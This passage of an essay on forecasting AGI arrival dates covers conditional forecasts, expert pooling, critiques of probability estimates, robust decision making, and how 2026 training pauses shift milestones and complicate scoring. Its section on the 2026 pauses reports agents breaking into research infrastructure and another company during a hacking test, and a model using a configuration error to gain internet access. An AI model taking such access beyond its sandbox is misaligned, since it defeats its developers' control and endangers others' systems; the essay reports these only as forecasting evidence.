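Metaculus can also isolate a risk event by making a question conditional on it. In one case, Metaculus asked when AGI would arrive if three AI labs constrained capabilities before 2026, and when it would arrive if they did not. The 15 forecasters gave 16 May 2030 with the constraint and 15 April 2028 without it, a difference of 25 months. A single curve cannot show this difference. But 15 people is a small group, and the difference may not be due to the constraint alone. Labs would be more likely to hold back after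 an alarming advance, which would itself suggest that AGI was close. The condition was not met, so Metaculus annulled the 2030 forecast, and its accuracy cannot be checked.

### Objections to a wide forecast

Some of the disagreement Ord cites is between people answering different questions. Amodei's milestone is a country of geniuses, while Erdil's is the full automation of remote work. If one expert is sure the first will arrive in 2030 and another is sure the second will arrive in 2045, both may be right. A mixture of their forecasts would span 15 years even though neither expert has any doubt.

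Ord warns readers about this and gives the definition behind each forecast. His best reply is a comparison from 2023, in which Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil all forecast when AI would be able to replace 99% of current fully remote jobs. Their medians still differed widely and each distribution was broad, so definitions can't explain all of the disagreement. But Ord's own milestone remains vague. He compares AGI to a cloud on a mountain, which hikers can plan for even though they can't say exactly when they have entered it. That is a good defence of using the term for planning, but AI might double the rate of scientific progress years before it could take over the world, and his forecast may be wider partly because he hasn't settled which of these matters.

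Pooling can also count the same doubt twice. Kokotajlo may have widened his distribution because he knows that Erdil disagrees with him. If Ord then averages the two, their disagreement enters once through Kokotajlo's width and again through the average. In the earlier example with three experts, suppose each would have had a log standard deviation of 0.8 instead of 1 before considering the others' views. Pooling those original views gives an 80% interval of about 2.4 to 42 years, compared with 2 to 50. The double counting has a modest effect here, and experts can avoid it by also publishing the forecast they would make without deferring to anyone.

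It is hard to tell whether a wide forecast reflects humility or a failure to use the evidence. Ord's argument from disagreement works best when the experts are equally reliable. If only some have studied the recent measurements, giving them all equal weight ignores information. Davidson deliberately sets such information aside to see what remains without it, but a forecaster who stops there leaves available evidence unused. In Ord's favour, nobody has yet shown which experts are more reliable, and people who know the same measurements well still disagree. For example, Lifland and Kokotajlo share a model and much of their data, yet their 90th percentiles for the Automated Coder are about forty years apart.

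A wide forecast also doesn't justify inaction. *Broad Timelines* compares a minister who picks the most convenient date in the range to a mayor who hears that a nearby volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't. *The practical value of flawed models* makes a similar point in reply to the blogger titotal, who had urged people to make plans that are robust to "extreme uncertainty". It argues that anyone that uncertain should accept a non-negligible chance of AGI within our lifetimes, because ruling it out would also require confidence.

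A broad distribution also implies how its author should revise it as time passes. Ord gives transformative AI about a 20% chance of arriving within five years and a 50% chance of arriving by 2038. If it has not arrived by 2031 and he learns nothing else, his probability for 2038 should fall to 0.3/0.8, or about 38%. If he still says 50%, he should be able to point to the evidence that justifies the higher number.

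## The case against giving probabilities

Ord calls AI timelines deeply uncertain but still gives a probability for arrival within five years. Other researchers argue that this is a mistake, because giving a precise probability under deep uncertainty implies knowledge that nobody has. They prefer to list the possible futures and look for a plan that works tolerably well in all of them.

Two of the main statements of this view in the AI debate are about catastrophe, and only some of their arguments also apply to timelines.

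### Narayanan and Kapoor on unreliable probabilities

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments should not act on estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction. They say a government must justify restricting what people may do, and that a forecaster's hunch is not enough to justify, for example, banning the open release of AI models. They do not object to such forecasts as an academic exercise.

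Narayanan and Kapoor see only three ways to justify a probability to a sceptic: past cases, a theory, or the forecaster's own judgement. Car insurers can use past cases because they have records of accidents among similar drivers, and their estimates might vary by 20% depending on which records they use. For extinction by AI, people have tried comparisons with the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor think none of these comparisons helps predict whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

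A theory can make up for a lack of observed cases, as it does for asteroid impacts. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts, know how their frequency falls with size, and can use physics to estimate how large an impact would cause a global catastrophe. There is no such theory of how technology and governments will develop.

Probabilities for such events have to come from judgement, and judgements differ widely. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, participants spent months trying to persuade each other. Afterwards, a quarter of the AI experts still put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters put it close to zero.

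Track records cannot show who is right about such small probabilities. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a probability below 1%. They calculate how many forecasts it would take for the other to have a 95% chance of scoring better. The answer is about a hundred million under the logarithmic rule, which scores forecasters by the logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened, and about a trillion under the Brier score, which averages the squared gap between the probability and the outcome.

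This argument is much weaker for arrival dates, because most of the probabilities that matter lie between 10% and 90%. Suppose each event in a set has a true probability of 50%. Under the logarithmic scoring rule, a forecaster who says 50% needs only about 65 independent questions to have a 95% chance of beating one who says 30%. The first arrival of AGI is a single event, but forecasters can build a record on smaller milestones. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that forecasting milestones is "more achievable and meaningful", and that skill at it is evidence about later milestones. Their argument still applies to the tails of a timeline forecast, such as a 1% chance that AGI arrives within months.

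The lack of past cases also makes it hard to forecast when AGI will arrive. Davidson had to choose a reference class for AGI, and the first-year probabilities he would accept differed by a factor of ten. But researchers have repeatedly measured AI capabilities as they advance towards AGI, and there is no comparable series from which to extrapolate the risk of extinction.

The complaint about theory applies directly to forecasts of AI timelines. Narayanan and Kapoor's example of a tenuous model is the assumption that AGI would need about as much computation as the human brain. Cotra's anchors and the ten-step estimate of running costs both depend on this assumption. Narayanan and Kapoor also point out that no model can estimate the probability that it is itself wrong. Lifland has the same difficulty when he adjusts his forecast for mistakes he doesn't know about.

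Narayanan and Kapoor's main worry about milestones is that they are poorly defined. More than 1,300 Metaculus forecasters gave a 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this estimate but think it means little for policy, because the question defines parity by performance on graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science.

One reader replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to see how Narayanan and Kapoor can be confident that restricting AI development is unnecessary. They want policies that help even if the risk is negligible, and the reader asked whether policies shouldn't also help if it is high. Ord makes a similar point about timelines with his comparison to a mayor who ignores a volcano.

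### Belief and plausibility

*Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, is also about catastrophe. Lohn objects more to relying on a single number than to using numbers.

He imagines a six-sided die of which you have seen three faces, one with a star and two blank. From these faces, you might put the probability of rolling a star at 1/3. But you know of only one star among the six faces, so your evidence supports a *Belief* of 1/6. Only two faces are certainly blank, so the *Plausibility* of a star is 4/6. The gap between Belief and Plausibility measures your ignorance. The roll is random, but the markings on the unseen faces are already fixed, much like the value of an uncertain attribute.

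Lohn writes an expert's view as three numbers that add up to 1: C for certainty that the event will happen, N for certainty that it will not, and I for ignorance. Then

Belief = C, Plausibility = C + I, and probability = C / (C + N).

Two experts might both give AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2035, but one has studied the question closely and answers [0.45, 0.45, 0.10], while the other has hardly any evidence and answers [0.05, 0.05, 0.90]. The first expert's Belief is 45% and Plausibility is 55%. The second's Belief is 5% and Plausibility is 95%. A government that hears only "50%" from each cannot tell that the second expert's forecast might change a lot after a little research.

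Belief and Plausibility have their own difficulties, because the combined values depend on how experts' answers are interpreted and which rule combines them. Lohn gives the example of two independent experts who are 15% and 20% certain of catastrophe. If the rest of each answer is ignorance, their combined Belief is 1 − 0.85 × 0.80, or 32%, because each adds a reason to expect catastrophe and neither offers a reason against it. If the experts are instead 85% and 80% certain that there will be no catastrophe, one standard rule gives a combined Belief of about 4%. Another rule treats the conflict between the experts as ignorance and gives a Belief of 3% and a Plausibility of 32%.

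Lohn admits that these methods can produce strange results and that experts would still be trying to quantify the unknowable. He wants policymakers to keep asking for probabilities, but also to ask how strong the evidence is for and against the event. These extra questions would be useful for timelines, but observers could not check the answers the way they check probabilities, because a Belief of 5% does not imply that such events happen 5% of the time.

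### Robust decision making

A government can also ask which plans would fail, and in what circumstances, without predicting when AI will arrive. *Robust Decision Making (RDM)* (Lempert, 2019) describes a method that uses computers to improve decisions without trying to improve predictions. RAND's *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* presents the method as a four-step cycle.

Suppose a government wants a team of inspectors who can test advanced AI systems before companies release them.

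1. Officials and analysts list the plans, the uncertainties and the measures of success. The government could hire experts from industry now, or fund a university programme that takes ten years to produce a large team.
2. A computer runs each plan through hundreds or thousands of futures, which combine different arrival dates, rates of progress and budgets.
3. Analysts search the results for the conditions under which each plan fails. The university programme might fail whenever AGI arrives within six years, whatever the budget. The hired team might fail if AGI takes fifteen years and a later government cuts its funding.
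4. Officials compare the trade-offs. If they don't like any of the plans, they revise one, for example by having the hired experts teach at the universities, and start again.

No one has to assign a probability to any of the futures. The analysis still shows officials that the university programme depends on AGI taking more than six years, and they can then decide whether to rely on that.

The method needs a way to work out what each plan would achieve in each future. Analysts who tested plans for the Colorado River's water supply against about 24,000 futures could use an existing simulation model of the river. There is no comparable model of how AI policies turn out, so analysts would have to rely on much rougher judgements. *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026) nevertheless recommends the method for AI. It argues that basing policies on contested assumptions leads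 to gridlock if people cannot agree, or to overconfident plans that fail when the future turns out differently.

### Choosing a plan by its regret

For the final comparison, officials can use *minimax regret*, a rule that requires no probabilities. A plan's regret in a given future is the gap between its result and the result of the best plan for that future. Under this rule, officials choose the plan whose largest regret is smallest.

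In the illustrative table below, a crash plan means preparing for AGI as fast as possible, a long plan means building up slowly, and a mixed plan means doing some of each. Each cell gives the payoff on an arbitrary scale, with the regret in brackets.

| Plan | Early arrival | Middle arrival | Late arrival | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crash | 10 (0) | 4 (2) | 1 (9) | 9 |
| Long | 0 (10) | 6 (0) | 10 (0) | 10 |
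| Mixed | 6 (4) | 6 (0) | 6 (4) | 4 |

The mixed plan is chosen because its payoff is never more than 4 points below that of the best plan. A forecaster who gives early, middle and late arrival probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20% would instead choose the crash plan, which has an expected payoff of 0.5 × 10 + 0.3 × 4 + 0.2 × 1 = 6.4, compared with 6 for the mixed plan and 3.8 for the long one. With probabilities of 20%, 30% and 50%, the long plan is best, with an expected payoff of 6.8. Two officials who disagree about these probabilities might accept the mixed plan as a compromise, since each expects its payoff to be less than one point below that of the plan they prefer.

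Minimax regret is less pessimistic than the max-min rule, which ranks plans only by their worst result. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025), a review of models that combine climate and economics, describes max-min as often too conservative. Here the mixed plan is best under both rules.

Adding a plan that the government does not choose can change which of the original plans it should prefer. Suppose someone adds an emergency plan that scores 16 points if AGI arrives early and nothing otherwise. The mixed plan's regret under early arrival rises from 4 to 10, because the best available score is now 16. The emergency plan's largest regret is also 10. The crash plan's is still 9, the lowest of any plan, so the government should now choose it over the mixed plan.

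The choice also depends on which futures officials list. The crash plan has the smallest maximum regret if they leave out late arrival, and the long plan does if they leave out early arrival. Unlikely futures count as much as likely ones, so someone has to decide which are plausible enough to include.

A government can use probabilities for some uncertainties and regret for others. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) does this for climate policy. It averages over the uncertain parameters within each of 100 model structures from the literature, but assigns no probabilities to the structures. It then chooses the policy with the smallest maximum regret across all 100. An AI forecaster could likewise average over next year's chip prices and treat exponential and faster-than-exponential growth as separate models, without assigning a probability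 to either.

### RAND's scenarios for AGI

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report for RAND drafted mostly by language models under the researchers' direction, applies some of these ideas to AGI. The researchers recommend using forecasts to build scenarios, not as dates to plan around. They point out that defence planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is.

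They rate predictions of specific dates as not very robust, because the predictions are sensitive to their inputs and no AGI forecast has yet resolved. They rate trends in computing power and investment as highly robust. In their scenarios, which correspond roughly to the columns of the regret table, AGI arrives between the late 2020s and early 2030s if present methods are enough, between the mid-2030s and the 2040s if it needs some new architectures, and in the 2050s or later if deep learning reaches fundamental limits. They give no probabilities for these scenarios.

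Some preparations are useful in every scenario, such as government experts who can test AI systems and forums for international coordination. Others depend on when AGI arrives. Strict near-term safety rules make sense if it is close, but if it is not, governments can reasonably wait to see what happens to jobs. Sarma and colleagues want governments to state their assumptions about timing openly and revisit them when the evidence changes, for instance if AI systems can complete software projects lasting several weeks on their own.

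They still treat the general move towards earlier dates in forecasts as a real signal, and they want more forecasts of how timelines would change under different policies. They note that a government cannot tell from a 20% chance of some event whether its own actions would change that chance.

Their scenarios also leave out most risk events, largely assuming that investment and progress will continue, though perhaps at different rates. They acknowledge that tighter credit, a public backlash or regulation could nearly halt AI development, but do not work out that scenario in detail. A planner who used only their three dates would therefore be relying on a conditional forecast, much like a reader of the AI Futures Project's timelines.

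### The probabilities behind a choice

Defenders of probabilities reply that people who refuse to state them still use them. *False Dichotomy Alert* (Tetlock, Lu and Mellers, 2022) makes this case against the risk analyst Nassim Taleb and his colleagues, who had dismissed forecasting tournaments as useless for rare, extreme events. Philip Tetlock's research on superforecasters came out of such tournaments.

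Tetlock and his co-authors think we don't have to choose between better probability estimates and awareness of systemic risk. Forecasters try to distinguish real threats from false ones, and policymakers decide how many false alarms they will tolerate. In the paper's illustrative figures, superforecasters who catch half of the real threats also raise the alarm for 16% of the false ones, compared with 31% for ordinary forecasters. Better forecasting therefore helps even a very cautious government.

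Tetlock and colleagues argue that without any judgement of likelihood, anyone with a frightening enough story could block any technology. Governments cannot afford to prepare fully for every threat, so they have to set priorities, and those priorities rest partly on unstated probabilities. For example, the scenarios in the RAND report must be "plausible", which presumably excludes any that seem too unlikely.

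The regret table shows how a choice implies weights. If middle arrival has a 30% chance, the mixed plan has the highest expected payoff only when the chance of early arrival is between 28% and about 46%, so an official who chooses that plan is acting as if the probability were in that range. The official might answer that the range is a by-product of the choice, not a belief, and that a range 18 points wide is not a precise forecast. But if good evidence put early arrival at 5%, the long plan would have an expected payoff of 8.3, and keeping to the mixed plan would mean giving up 2.3 points.

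Tetlock and his colleagues concede that their methods may do little to improve judgements of increasingly rare events. The tournaments mostly used questions with probabilities between 10% and 90%. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) also accept that tournaments are poorly suited to existential risk, because feedback is slow and good short-term proxies are hard to find. Feedback on AGI dates is also slow, but time horizons and smaller milestones at least provide proxies.

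Taleb, Richman and colleagues (2023), in *The Probability Conflation*, replied that expert judgement fails to reflect tail risk, and that the probability of an extreme event can be a poor guide to its expected size. Similarly, the probability of arrival by a given date can be a poor guide to the mean wait. In the earlier worked example, a wider spread raised the mean wait without changing the chance of arrival within five years. Publishing a whole distribution would reveal the wider spread, but it would not show that anyone can estimate the tail.

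Declining to give probabilities also makes a forecast hard to check. Negele, Juijn and colleagues (2025) write in *Europe and the geopolitics of AGI* that it is plausible that AGI could emerge between 2030 and 2040 or even earlier. If it arrives in 2029, the words "or even earlier" cover it. If it arrives in 2045, an earlier date may still have been plausible. If they had given the range a probability, observers could have scored it together with other forecasts. Without probabilities, observers can't show whether forecasters are well or badly calibrated.

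### Asking underwriters to price written scenarios

*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes a compromise for catastrophic AI risks. One group writes detailed scenarios, and insurance underwriters then estimate the probability of each and the losses it would cause. Decision-makers combine the estimates into summary statistics, and the process repeats as the writers think of new scenarios.

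The idea builds on an exercise in American terrorism insurance. In 2024 the government asked insurers to estimate their losses from an imaginary car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium over Atlanta. The government specified the street corner, the amount of explosive and the wind direction. Nothing like this had happened, but the insurers could compare the description with the buildings and workers they covered.

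Carpenter and colleagues divide possible catastrophes into those nobody has imagined, those people have imagined but not seen, and those that have already happened. Writing scenarios moves events out of the unimagined group. Scenarios help correct the habit of expecting only what has happened before, and may also calm people if a frightening story turns out to require a long chain of unlikely steps.

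They start from a standard insurance model, in which total losses by time t are

X(t) = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N(t),

where N(t) is the number of events so far and each Z is the loss from one of them. The same formula would work for timelines, with months of delay in place of money, as in the earlier example of a recurring event that causes a delay each time. Writers could describe a blockade of Taiwan or a court ruling on training data, and people who know the chip industry or copyright law could estimate its probability and the resulting delay.

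The details that make a scenario easier to assess also make it less likely. A bomb has almost no chance of going off at a particular corner on a particular morning, so the underwriters have to estimate the risk of the whole class of attacks it represents. A vivid description can also make people overestimate a probability, as Tversky and Koehler found with causes of death. Carpenter and his colleagues recommend keeping the underwriters independent of the scenario writers. This should stop the writers from defending their own scenarios, but a well-told story could still influence the underwriters who read it.

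## How much delay disruptions cause, and how they complicate scoring

How a forecaster treats risk events matters only if those events can noticeably change the arrival date. AI companies interrupted some of their own work several times in 2026, which gives some idea of how much delay a small disruption causes. Wars, laws and treaties could cause far longer delays, but none has yet stopped AI development.

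### The pauses of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test of their hacking skills. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that on 20 July OpenAI shut down the container service it used for training because agents had compromised its research infrastructure. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training where a model learns by trial and error, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the company's largest planned run was still on hold in mid-August, while smaller ones continued. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the large run restarted on 28 August. If the hold began on 20 July, it lasted 39 days.

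Anthropic also paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks that summer. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that these changes of pace were a good first step, but that the industry needed predictable, verifiable slowdowns.

OpenAI again stopped training its most capable models on 20 September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that training resumed on 1 October, and Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* quotes the company's count of 11 days for the pause.

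In November Dario Amodei announced a delay at Anthropic that no incident had prompted. He said that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from an enormous body of text. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) reports that Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its security by January.

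Other delays affected release, not training. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI slowed the release of GPT-6 Astra, its most capable model, on 7 August. OpenAI released the model less than four weeks later, on 3 September. On 28 September it halted the rollout of the successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, over unauthorised behaviour, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Work on later versions seems to have continued, but the evidence is thin. *2027*, a post on the personal blog therandomarchivist, mentions that OpenAI had assessed an "Astra 6.2" by mid-November.

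Whether a release delay moves an arrival date depends on the milestone. The Forecasting Research Institute's definition of AGI requires commercial availability, so shelving GPT-6.1 Astra would have postponed AGI if the model had met the rest of the definition. An Automated Coder can arrive inside a company without a public release, so delays to internal use matter more for that milestone. UNN reports that Anthropic postponed the full internal deployment of one frontier model, which would have kept some of its researchers from using it.

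### How far a pause moves the arrival date

A six-week pause can delay a milestone by less than six weeks. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, put Anthropic's pretraining delay into the AI Futures Project's model. Dangerous capabilities arrived a median of two or three days later, although he thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect. The delay is short because research continues during the pause, and the later run can presumably use what the researchers learn.

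Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days after training each frontier model before using it to improve later ones. Lifland estimates that keeping this promise throughout the period of rapid progress would cause a median delay of about two weeks for the Superhuman AI Researcher and about four weeks for AI that can do nearly all white-collar work. A short wait that recurs with every new model can therefore delay progress more than a single longer pause.

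The date of the milestone depends only on the first company to reach it, which also limits the effect of one company's pause. Suppose the leader is 24 months from an Automated Coder and its closest rival is 25 months away. If the leader loses six weeks, the rival arrives first and the milestone slips by only one month. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is a good measure of what Anthropic might lose to competitors, but not of the delay to AI as a whole.

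Progress can also catch up after a restriction ends. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* considers a policy that limits the computing power used for training. If the policy ends suddenly or companies evade it, rapid progress follows, provided that companies can largely get back to where they would have been without it. During a one-year ban on large training runs, for example, factories might keep making chips, so companies could start much larger runs the day after the ban ended. A war that destroyed the factories would leave no such stock of chips. Two events that stop training for the same length of time can therefore cause very different delays.

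Some of the safeguards will outlast the pauses. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it monitors. If that increase applied to all of OpenAI's computing, and its computing power grew fourfold a year, the delay would be about seven weeks. This is an upper limit, because OpenAI monitors only part of its work. The Hans India's *OpenAI resumes AI training without live internet* reports that the company also now trains its frontier models without internet access. These safeguards began with a risk event, but for anyone forecasting in 2027 they are uncertain attributes.

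The pauses have not visibly slowed progress on the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR found that since October 2025 Anthropic's models had improved on the index about twice as fast as before. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi points out that if only public models count, one could argue for a single jump with Anthropic's Mythos model and no change in the rate. But the index would hardly show the effect of such short pauses. It has been rising by about 15 points a year, so even a complete two-week halt would reduce that gain by only about 0.6 points. METR's figures also describe Anthropic, while the best-documented pauses of the summer were at OpenAI.

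OpenAI's own figures are less clear. Naam finds in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the time horizon of OpenAI's systems on real research tasks, at an 80% success rate, grew much more slowly from June to October than either *AI 2027* or METR's trend would predict. He attributes the shortfall to the messiness of real work. Both of OpenAI's pauses fell within those months and may have contributed, but Naam found a gap between benchmarks and real work regardless of the pauses, and a few weeks of lost training would explain only a small part of the shortfall.

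All these delays are small compared with the uncertainty about the technology. In November, Lifland and colleagues used several methods to estimate when the Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive. One simple extrapolation gave July 2027 and another gave mid-2028. Their full model gave February 2027 when they kept only the simulations that matched METR's estimate of recent acceleration. These estimates differ by more than a year, compared with a delay of days from the pretraining hold.

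### Wars, laws and shortages

Larger events are harder to estimate, and few published forecasts give both a current probability and a length of delay. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders gave war and regulation each a 30% chance of derailing AGI by 2043, but those figures date from 2023 and depend on how late they expected the technology to arrive.

Political support for regulation has grown since then. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, describes growing calls in Washington for restrictions and reports that OpenAI's leaders have proposed limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls a pause infeasible and undesirable but wants Congress to slow development. He suggests a law that would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to build its successors. Lifland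 expects this wait to delay the Superhuman AI Researcher by about two months and the automation of white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. He generously assumes the rule would start in January 2027 and cover every small improvement.

In September, Amodei (2026) said in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that "an extra year or two" before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. The extra time is an aim, and he did not say how likely companies and governments were to achieve it. Lifland's estimate suggests that a 60-to-90-day wait would not be enough to gain that much time.

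An international agreement could last much longer. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project told Axios' *First look* that its plan would spread the development of superintelligence over "maybe a decade or so". The group knows that its audience may not listen. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* is more hopeful about domestic regulation than about international restraint, though fairly pessimistic about both. It adds that political will might change dramatically as AI transforms the world, and that the narrow supply chain for AI chips would help governments enforce a limit.

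A forecaster can compare these events by multiplying each one's probability by the length of the delay it would cause. The probabilities in the table below are illustrative, as is the four-year delay from a war. A 10% chance of war over the next few years is between 3% and 14%, the three-year chances given by the yearly rates of 1% and 5% used earlier.

| Event | Assumed probability | Delay if it happens | Probability × delay |
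|---|---|---|---|
| A law imposes a 60-to-90-day wait | 50% | 2 months | 1 month |
| Companies slow down enough to gain "a year or two" | 25% | 18 months | 4.5 months |
| A war over Taiwan | 10% | 4 years | 5 months |
| An international agreement postpones superintelligence to 2040 | 10% | 10 years | 12 months |

The agreement is unlikely, but it contributes more expected delay than the other three events together. (The rows overlap, since an agreement might include the waiting period, so the total would be somewhat less than their sum.) A forecaster who looks mainly at the pauses of 2026 will therefore miss most of the delay that disruptions could cause.

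Whether a delay of this size is large depends on how wide the forecast is. In August, Kokotajlo's forecast for the Automated Coder was much narrower than Lifland's. The table below is based on a lognormal curve fitted to each man's two dates, plus a hypothetical 10% chance of an agreement that begins at once and delays the milestone by ten years.

| Forecaster | Median | Median with possible agreement | 90th percentile | 90th percentile with possible agreement |
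|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | November 2027 | January 2028 | April 2030 | End of 2036 |
| Lifland | January 2030 | Early 2031 | 2070 | 2071 |

Kokotajlo's median hardly moves, but his 90th percentile moves by more than six years because scenarios with an agreement now make up almost all of the last tenth of his distribution. Lifland's 90th percentile moves by only about a year because technical uncertainty already extends his forecast to very late dates. Someone with a narrow forecast therefore has more reason to account for risk events than someone with a broad one, at least when stating how late the milestone might be.

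The probabilities for particular dates change most where the forecast has most of its weight. If an event has probability q and causes a delay of D, the chance of arrival by date t falls by

q × [F(t) − F(t − D)].

The term in brackets is the share of arrivals that would otherwise have come in the last period of length D before the date. Lifland and his colleagues gave AI that can do all white-collar work a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028. If the chance is 50% and the wait is lognormal, with a median of 14 months and a log standard deviation of 0.8, a delay of four months that is sure to happen cuts the chance of arrival before 2028 to 34%. The chance of arrival within ten years stays above 99%. A waiting period of that length could therefore decide whether a forecast for next year comes true without making any difference to a plan for the 2040s.

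Slower growth in computing power has the opposite pattern, delaying distant milestones more than near ones. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) uses a model in which time horizons depend on computing power and algorithms, and researchers need computing power to find better algorithms. If computing power and time horizons have both been growing at constant rates, halving the growth rate of computing power also halves that of time horizons. If this happens a year from now, a milestone that was two years away slips by one year, because the second year's progress takes twice as long, and a milestone that was four years away slips by three years.

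The model assumes that AI will not speed up software research so much that progress accelerates without more chips. METR's findings at Anthropic make that assumption less safe than it was in 2025. A shortage of chips may also arrive gradually. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* predicts that larger projects will take longer to complete and that investors will wait to see returns before spending more. This slowdown is an uncertain attribute, since it would happen even without a war or export ban.

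### Scoring a forecast that has a condition

Suppose a forecaster who leaves out all these events gives a 60% chance that an Automated Coder will arrive by the end of 2028 if nobody substantially slows development. If nobody does, observers can score the forecast like any other. If a treaty halts training in 2027, the condition fails and the forecast is void, as when Metaculus annulled its question about labs constraining capabilities. The forecaster is then not penalized for leaving out the treaty, but a bad technical forecast may never count against them either.

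Scoring is harder when people disagree about whether a forecast's condition held. The AI Futures Project's August forecasts were conditional on progress going as fast as is technically feasible. Read literally, this condition was already false when the project published them, because OpenAI's largest run was still on hold. OpenAI said that its new security requirements had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". On that literal reading, nobody could score the forecasts, whatever happens to the technology.

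Some of the stoppage was arguably a technical necessity, because a company has to repair its infrastructure after agents break into it. That explains the shutdown of 20 July better than it explains Anthropic's decision to hold back pretraining when no incident had occurred. OpenAI's summer pause was partly repair and partly a decision to demand stronger evidence of safe behaviour, and it would be hard to say how many days went to each.

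The project's November wording, which assumes no "substantial deliberate slowdown", is easier to apply. All the 2026 pauses were at least partly deliberate, so the dispute is about whether they were "substantial". A pause that moves the milestone by two or three days does not seem substantial, though Amodei used that word for it. The forecasters could settle this in advance by setting a limit, for instance that the condition fails if deliberate measures delay the milestone by more than three months. Someone would then have to estimate the delay, and if the estimate came from the forecasters' own model, a mistake in the model could affect both the forecast and the decision about whether to count it.

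Defining the condition by a limit on observable actions avoids this. For example, the condition might fail if any of the three leading companies stops more than half of its training for more than 60 days. Outsiders would still need a way to check whether that had happened. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date for pretraining, or will see the day it starts. Its author still believes that Anthropic moved something, because the company also mentioned a delay of more than a month in its share offering prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. Amodei wants independent evaluators to work inside AI companies with roughly the same access as employees. These evaluators could also confirm when training stopped and restarted.

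People may also disagree about the milestone. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) quotes OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who personally believes that the company has reached AGI but leaves users to decide. If both the milestone and the condition are vague, a forecaster could explain away almost any result by calling the pauses substantial if the AI comes late and insubstantial if it comes early.

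### Which futures remain undisturbed

Even a clear condition can give a misleading score, because slowdowns are more likely in some futures than in others. The futures without a slowdown are therefore a biased sample.

In a hypothetical set of 100 possible futures, progress is naturally fast in half and slow in the other half. If nobody slowed development, 80% of the fast futures and 20% of the slow ones would reach the milestone by a certain date. But fast progress alarms people, so slowdowns occur in 60% of the fast futures and only 10% of the slow ones.

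| | Fast futures | Slow futures | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All futures | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Would reach the milestone in time if nobody slowed development | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Have no slowdown | 20 | 45 | 65 |
| Have no slowdown and reach the milestone in time | 16 | 9 | 25 |

If nobody slowed development in any of the 100 futures, 50 of them, or 50%, would reach the milestone in time. Among the 65 futures in which nobody in fact slows development, 25 do, or about 38%. The two conditions sound alike, but the percentages differ because slow futures make up half of the total and 69% of those without a slowdown.

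Suppose a forecaster is asked how likely the technology is to arrive by a given date if no one intervenes, and correctly answers 50%. Observers void the forecasts where someone does intervene and score the rest. Over many such questions, the technology arrives by the date in only 38% of the scored cases, so the forecaster looks overconfident despite having made no mistake. A forecaster who said 38% would look well calibrated, but a government that used this figure to decide whether to intervene would underestimate how fast the technology could advance.

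The AI Futures Project forecasts when advanced AI would arrive if disruptions were removed from every possible future. A platform that annuls conditional questions when their condition fails can only score forecasts about the futures in which no disruption would have happened anyway.

The direction of the error depends on what causes the slowdowns. The 2026 slowdowns followed signs of rapid progress. OpenAI cited rapid progress in its internal research as one reason for slowing down, and Amodei's first reason for wanting a slower pace was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since the summer. A collapse in investment, by contrast, would be more likely if AI had disappointed investors. If, in that case, slowdowns occurred in 10% of the fast futures and 60% of the slow ones, the milestone would arrive in time in 40 of the 65 futures without a slowdown, or 62%, and the same forecaster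 would look too cautious.

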